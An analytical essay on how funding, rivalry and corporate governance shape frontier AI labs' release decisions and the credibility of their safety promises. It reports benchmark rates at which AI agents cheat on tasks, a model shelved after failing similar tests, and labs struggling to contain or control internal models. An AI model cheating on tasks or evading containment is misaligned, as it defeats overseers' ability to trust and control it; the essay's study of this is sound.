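The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, lets outsiders compare the models that labs chose to release. It covers 25 scenarios in which an AI agent can complete a task honestly or cheat.

| Model | Developer | Main source of money | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Investors and customers | 0.8% |
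| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Customers and investors | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Profits from other business | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Parent company and its investors | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Profits from other business | 62.8% |

The best and worst results are 1.9 nines apart. Financial pressure in other industries had effects of around a tenth of a nine, so a gap this wide probably has some other cause.

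Funding doesn't explain how the models rank on cheating. The company with the largest losses made the model that cheated least, while the model that cheated most came from the company with the largest profits. Google funded both of its models, yet they are 0.9 nines apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the older of the two, and developers may put less work into the behaviour of a small, cheap model than into that of their best one. A lab might also have trained its model on situations similar to Gray Swan's.

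Differences near the top of the table deserve less weight. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

GPT-6.2's low cheating rate fits the idea that OpenAI gained something by shelving GPT-6.1, which had failed tests of similar behaviour. But GPT-6.1 might also have cheated less than its competitors, and Gray Swan can't test it because OpenAI never released the model.

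### Cash, lost sales and rivals

The same three questions apply to each of these decisions: whether the developer had the resources to wait, what it would have lost by waiting, and whether a rival was close.

| Decision | Could it afford to wait? | What waiting would have cost | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, with Microsoft's backing | Attention, if Google went first | Google, whose conference was the next day |
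| OpenAI shortens tests, early 2025 | Yes | Some weeks of sales of new models | Google and others |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report, March 2025 | Yes, from profits | A few weeks of use | OpenAI |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | Almost nothing | None that OpenAI mentioned |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Yes | Some sales, limited by scarce computers | None had announced a comparable model |
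| OpenAI slows Astra, then releases it, August and September 2026 | Yes | Sales of its main new model | Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | An improvement to a model already on sale | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 |

All seven answers in the second column are the same, so we can't tell from these cases what a frontier lab would do if it were about to run out of money. Inflection AI and Adept, two smaller labs that struggled to afford to compete, ended more like Argo than like Uber's self-driving unit. In 2024 most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, and Adept's founders and part of its team went to Amazon.

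Rivalry is a better explanation for the hurried launches, especially that of GPT-4o, but it doesn't always make a lab ship sooner. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then delayed other products to improve ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure*. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1, even though Anthropic was either closer behind OpenAI or further ahead of it than Google had been in 2024.

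The amount a lab would lose by waiting fits the cases of restraint somewhat better. When Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, each had another strong model on sale. OpenAI needed Astra more, and it was only weeks late. But OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by holding back the GPT-4o update, and it released the update anyway.

The kind of warning may explain that exception. In 2025 a few testers felt that something was wrong, but every score was good. In 2026 GPT-6.1 did measurably worse than its predecessor on two tests. People can stop a launch much more easily with a bad score than with a feeling, particularly when those who want the launch have numbers to support it. If this explanation is right, a lab that cuts its spending on new tests could release more flawed models without anyone deciding to ignore a warning. Only two cases support it, and OpenAI had also promised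 after the first to take such feelings more seriously.

### What staff say about the pressure

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is some evidence of rivalry between the companies, because employees who believed their own employer could safely slow down alone would have less reason to ask governments for help. It is not evidence that the companies are short of cash, since an international agreement would do little to fix that.

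Altman made a similar argument as chief executive. At a staff meeting in September 2026, according to Siddiqui, he discussed a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, though such an agreement would be hard to reach. Executives have an interest in blaming competitors, because it excuses their own speed, and each would lose less in a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone. Their complaint could still be true. In the race models, a developer that sincerely wants to slow down behaves much like one that doesn't, as long as it expects its rivals to continue.

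Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that both companies have had trouble containing or controlling those models in tests. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop.

These people know more than any outsider, and many presumably own shares that a long delay could make less valuable, so their worries go against their financial interest. But they spoke anonymously, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter or sign a letter than contented ones. They were also describing the danger of the models rather than the reasons for a release date. The models they fear most were still unreleased, so on this evidence the labs were holding back.

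A lab loses less by holding a model back if its own staff can use it. The model can write code and help with research, which may bring the next product forward, while customers and competitors have no access to it. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would relieve much of the pressure to ship, but it wouldn't remove the danger. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI had cited the growing risks of developing and testing models internally as a reason for its pause in August.

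## Whether funding terms and company charters make safety promises credible

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back models that many of their own employees thought unsafe. Whether they would still hold them back if that became more expensive depends partly on who has power inside each company and where its money comes from.

A *safety commitment* is a developer's stated promise to test, delay, restrict or withhold a system under given conditions. It is a *credible commitment* if outsiders can expect the developer to keep it because breaking it would be costly or impossible. Sincerity isn't enough, since sincere people can leave, change their minds or run out of money. Four questions help to judge a promise:

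1. Who can stop a release?
2. Who can remove that person?
3. Who can rewrite the promise?
4. Could the company survive keeping it?

Suppose Osier's chief executive promises hospitals that she won't release its X-ray software until it reads 99.9% of scans correctly. She can stop a release, but investors control the board and can dismiss her. She published the promise on Osier's website, where she can change it in an afternoon. Osier has enough cash for twelve months, so it can keep the promise only if its engineers reach 99.9% in that time. Hospitals shouldn't rely on this promise, even if she means it.

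The table gives rough answers for four frontier labs, including Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024.

| Lab | Who can stop a release? | Who can remove them? | Who can rewrite the promise? | Could it survive a long delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, the board, or a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls it | The nonprofit's directors, who choose their own successors | OpenAI for its testing rules; the nonprofit for the charter, under the eye of two state attorneys general | For about two years, after which it needs new investors |
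| Anthropic | Managers or the board | The founders and an independent trust, which share control of the board | Anthropic, for its testing rules | Probably, though it has huge computing bills ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Google's managers | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | Google | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its managers | Unknown, because the terms are private | Its managers | Yes, while it stays small |

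### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations couldn't pay for the computers it wanted, so in 2019 it moved its work into a company that could take investors' money. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the nonprofit's directors kept full control of this company and apparently had no duty to make a profit. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

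OpenAI also capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. A cap should make investors less eager for a rushed release because they can't keep all the gains, but this one was very high. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that Microsoft had invested $13 billion and would have had to make $1.3 trillion to reach a hundredfold cap. Even at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in late 2026, a 27% stake like Microsoft's would be worth about $340 billion, or 26 times its investment.

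The directors' own power looked much stronger, since they could stop any release and nobody else could remove them or rewrite the mission. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were apparently worried, among other things, that he was selling products too hastily. They had learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterwards.

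Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him there. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Five days after firing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave.

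OpenAI's directors had legal control of the company, but the company could not survive if they used that control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in a company's profits. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and owned 49% of the business. Many employees also owned shares, and were about to sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A charter that takes votes away from shareholders does not stop superstakeholders from leaving.

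However, this episode was an imperfect test of a safety promise. The directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular release, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety. Employees who refused to lose their chief executive might still have tolerated a month's delay to one model.

Investors later used their money to change the structure. SoftBank made part of its 2025 investment conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with one that had no cap. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year, SoftBank could have cut the $40 billion round to $20 billion. Investors usually tie staged funding to milestones such as a working product or a first customer, so it was unusual for SoftBank to tie it to OpenAI dropping its promise to cap profits.

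OpenAI had planned to go further and end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan after talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who regulate the nonprofit and whose approval OpenAI needed. Investors got rid of the cap, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director. The attorneys general therefore protected a promise of nonprofit control that OpenAI was ready to give up.

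Since October 2025 OpenAI has been a *public benefit corporation*, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This duty is usually weak. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce it, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Courts also rarely overrule directors who decided carefully and had no conflict of interest.

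The attorneys general attached stronger conditions in OpenAI's case:

- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own tests.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

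Investors who hold two thirds of the shares not owned by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation or its committee neglects the mission. Among the arrangements at frontier labs, this comes closest to a promise that the company can't change alone.

The main weakness of OpenAI's structure is that nearly the same people sit on both its nonprofit and for-profit boards. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that Altman had selected the current board. Fried also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for easier terms if the structure makes its shares hard to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but its head of safety systems defended the decision, so the episode doesn't show whether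 the safety committee would overrule managers.

Fried and Reiter also think people appointed to guard a mission can go too far in defending it. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the partner the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. At OpenAI, the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, and several researchers who shared their concerns eventually left.

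Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But both boards took drastic actions that their opponents could not ignore. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, so a committee that can only halt releases may find its power easier to use.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

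Anthropic chose its structure more freely, since it did not begin as a charity. It is also a public benefit corporation, but it did not think that was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust to choose some of its directors. According to the company, the trustees do not own its shares or share in its profits. Its board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees now elect one another for one-year terms.

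*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first and three later. But a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the terms or shown that the trust could do anything investors disliked. Fried told Gioino that the investors' "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who can lose their positions will back off before they do much damage. Both views imply that the easier it is to dismiss the trustees, the less they can protect a promise that costs investors money.

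Anthropic changed the arrangement before it sold shares to the public. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company told investors that the trust's directors would form a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, gives the details:

- The trust elects three directors.
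- Shareholders elect another three, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of those votes.
- The trust nominates a seventh, but it can't appoint or remove this person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

If the trust's three directors wanted to hold a model back and the founders' three wanted to release it, the seventh director would decide, and the trust could not replace that person on its own. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can influence a release only through the directors they choose, and the release might be complete before they had replaced anyone.

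Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. In October its members were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty.

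The founders' special share has no right to profits, and selling more stock to the public does not dilute its votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the seven founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

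This share protects Anthropic from investors who want faster returns, much as the votes of Alphabet's founders protected Waymo. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales suggested unequal voting rights as one remedy for what they call "amoral drift", in which market pressure makes companies drop their social goals. But the founders' votes protect a safety promise only while the founders want to keep it.

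The founders' wealth gives them a reason to want a higher share price. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $23 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4.7 billion at that price. The pledge reduces what a founder personally gains from a higher share price, but someone who plans to give $19 billion to causes they care about still has that incentive.

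Employees also own shares, and Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell 10% of them on the first day. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but they also supply Anthropic with computers, and a supplier of scarce computers can pressure a customer without having a vote itself.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has already faced one such test. The US government wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national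 security risk.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about this dispute. The company said it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases. Anthropic had kept its promise despite the risk to its business, but the promise concerned how customers use its models, so this is only indirect evidence about whether it would delay releasing a model.

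Warnings like these can help a company keep a promise. Investors who knew about the public purpose when they bought their shares will find it harder to claim that the company deceived them if a delay costs them money. Anthropic also told investors that buyers of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

Disclosure can also lead investors to expect a weaker safety promise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reports that it offered to accept outside evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to help build the next ones. Investors who bought shares on those terms have no reason to expect the company to pause development for long.

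The prospectus is also much more useful to investors than to the public. Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers harm to other people mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic, and that the company's separate public-benefit disclosures describe its efforts rather than its results. An outsider could read both and still not know whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

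Investors were not deterred from buying Anthropic's shares, which sold at $83 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Reports that put the company's November fundraising at nearly $120 billion presumably counted other money too. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. That was 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

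A company can therefore tell investors that it may put a public purpose before their profits and still raise a record sum. We can't tell from the share price whether the investors believed it. They may have expected Anthropic to keep its promises cheaply, or to give them up if they became expensive.

Money makes safety promises easier to keep. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the sale. If a delay cost the company half its third-quarter revenue, or about $8.5 billion a quarter, that cash would last almost four years if its costs stayed the same. Its large computing commitments will raise those costs, but it could clearly afford to delay one model by several months. But managers of a listed company have to answer to stock-market analysts every quarter, and that pressure may have raised injury rates at the companies Caskey and Ozel studied.

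### A rich parent and a lab without products

Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Google's managers therefore decide when to release a model, and Google can rewrite its safety policy without approval from a trust or nonprofit.

Of the four labs, Google DeepMind could most easily bear the financial cost of keeping a safety promise, because Alphabet's other businesses make so much money. Yet Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. Financial strength evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to the spirit of a promise, at least when no outsider can enforce it.

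Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. When it started in June 2024, it said it would build only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and that its business model would insulate its work "from short-term commercial pressures". Investors put in $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2025. A small lab could operate for years on that money, but at OpenAI's expected rate of spending in late 2026, it would last about 20 days.

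Nobody outside the company appears to have the power to hold it to this plan. Gioino reports that Sutskever did not give his company independent guardians like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that he might release something earlier, partly because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. That may be a good reason, but his remark also shows how easily a founder can revise a promise to wait. The terms on which the investors can press for a return are private.

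### Policies that a company can rewrite

Most safety commitments are in company policies, which are much easier to change than charters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-known example:

- In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures.
- In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by some employees who had access to its systems.
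- In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause alone. It said it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised to publish regular risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the last change in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), arguing that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The argument is reasonable, since in Tan's model a developer that holds back alone still suffers the catastrophe if its rival goes ahead. An honest conditional promise may also be worth more than an absolute one that nobody expects the company to keep.

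But competitors were also racing ahead in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. By the time Anthropic rewrote it, keeping the promise had become more expensive, which is when a promise is most useful. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers punish a company that cheats. A company that openly rewrites its policy before the policy takes effect has not cheated, so it may lose very little trust. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly afterwards, which suggests that few customers left over the change.

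The other large labs have similar exceptions. OpenAI's depends on what its rivals release, and Google said in its 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If all three used these exceptions, a release by the least careful developer could weaken the promises of the rest.

A company could make its safety policy harder to rewrite without giving up the right to correct mistakes. For example, it could apply weaker rules only to models whose training starts after the change, so that managers could not lower a standard for a model about to fail it. It could also require changes to be approved by people who own no shares, such as Anthropic's trustees.

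### Damages and insurance

Courts and insurers can make a safety promise more credible, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. The large labs have a lot to lose. Anthropic, for example, was worth roughly $1.7 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a court could in principle make it pay for a $10 billion accident in full. In Shavell's model, a company that can pay for all the harm it might cause takes proper care to avoid it.

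In a true catastrophe, such as an accident that did $17 trillion of harm, Anthropic could pay for at most a tenth of the harm, even if its shares kept their value. In the release model, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm releases with one fewer nine of reliability than a developer that bears all of it.

Insurance can't fill that gap. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. A law requiring full cover would therefore effectively ban the riskiest models. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower. A single award the size of the $243 million one against Tesla would use up most of the $300 million.

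Partial insurance could still help if insurers inspected a developer's tests before setting the price. But an insurer that will pay at most $300 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $1 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so its inspectors would probably concentrate on common, moderate accidents.

Lawsuits also work best for harm to identifiable people. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths to which they say ChatGPT contributed. Courts can set damages in such cases, but, as with Tesla, an award may come years after the harm. Lawsuits may also make developers less candid. Anthropic told investors that others might use its public statements about AI risks against it in court, according to Chakravorti. A developer that publishes a worrying test result gives future opponents evidence, which it could avoid by never running the test.

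### Auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to form internal safety teams, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check.

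In Klein and Leffler's model, a promise is worth keeping only if outsiders are likely enough to discover when it is broken. Auditors can help them discover this, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

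For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

An AI model is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, and an AI auditor may depend on the developer for access and computers as well as fees. But the White House could copy most of the Gujarat design by having the six companies pay into a common fund and a government body choose each company's auditor. Even an honest auditor can only report a problem unless somebody else has the power to stop the release.

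### Why binding every rival makes a promise cheaper

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. Labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

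The waiting period covers work inside the lab, so it addresses a danger that a ban on early sales would miss. A lab that waited alone would lose a lot of ground to its rivals. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days is between half and four fifths of a doubling, and could take a lab from slightly ahead to clearly behind. If every lab had to wait, none would lose ground to another.

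In the release model's worked example, a close rival raised the cost of waiting from $5 million a month to $50 million and cut the best delay from 23.6 months to 11.6. If a rule held the rival to the same standard, the extra $45 million a month would disappear and the best delay would return to 23.6 months.

Such a rule also reduces the temptation to break a promise. In the earlier example of a company with impatient investors, customers' trust was worth $667 million and skipping the safety tests brought in $1 billion. If half of that gain came from reaching customers before a rival, a common rule would reduce it to $500 million. The company would then keep its word, even with equally impatient investors.

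A single well-governed lab may achieve little. Fried and Reiter expect developers without guardians to take the opportunities that a more careful developer gives up. Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, similarly argued in 2023 that even the most creative company structures can't replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long run, according to Board Agenda.

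A rule that doesn't cover every rival still helps, but less. Suppose foreign labs it doesn't cover accounted for a third of the threat in the worked example. Waiting would cost $20 million a month, four times as much as with no rival, and the best delay would be 16.4 months, 7.2 months shorter than with no rival. The benefit of an American law therefore depends on how close the labs it can't cover are to the leaders.

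David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the law to protect themselves. A waiting period for every company does tend to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to the most capable models, so that a smaller company would have to wait only once it had nearly caught up.

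Enforcement may be harder. The rule would apply to a "much stronger" model, so a lab could try to avoid it by making many small improvements and using each one immediately. Regulators would have to compare every new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, and they would need access to the lab's unreleased models. The lab would also have reason to understate its progress to regulators, even though it has reason to advertise that progress to investors.
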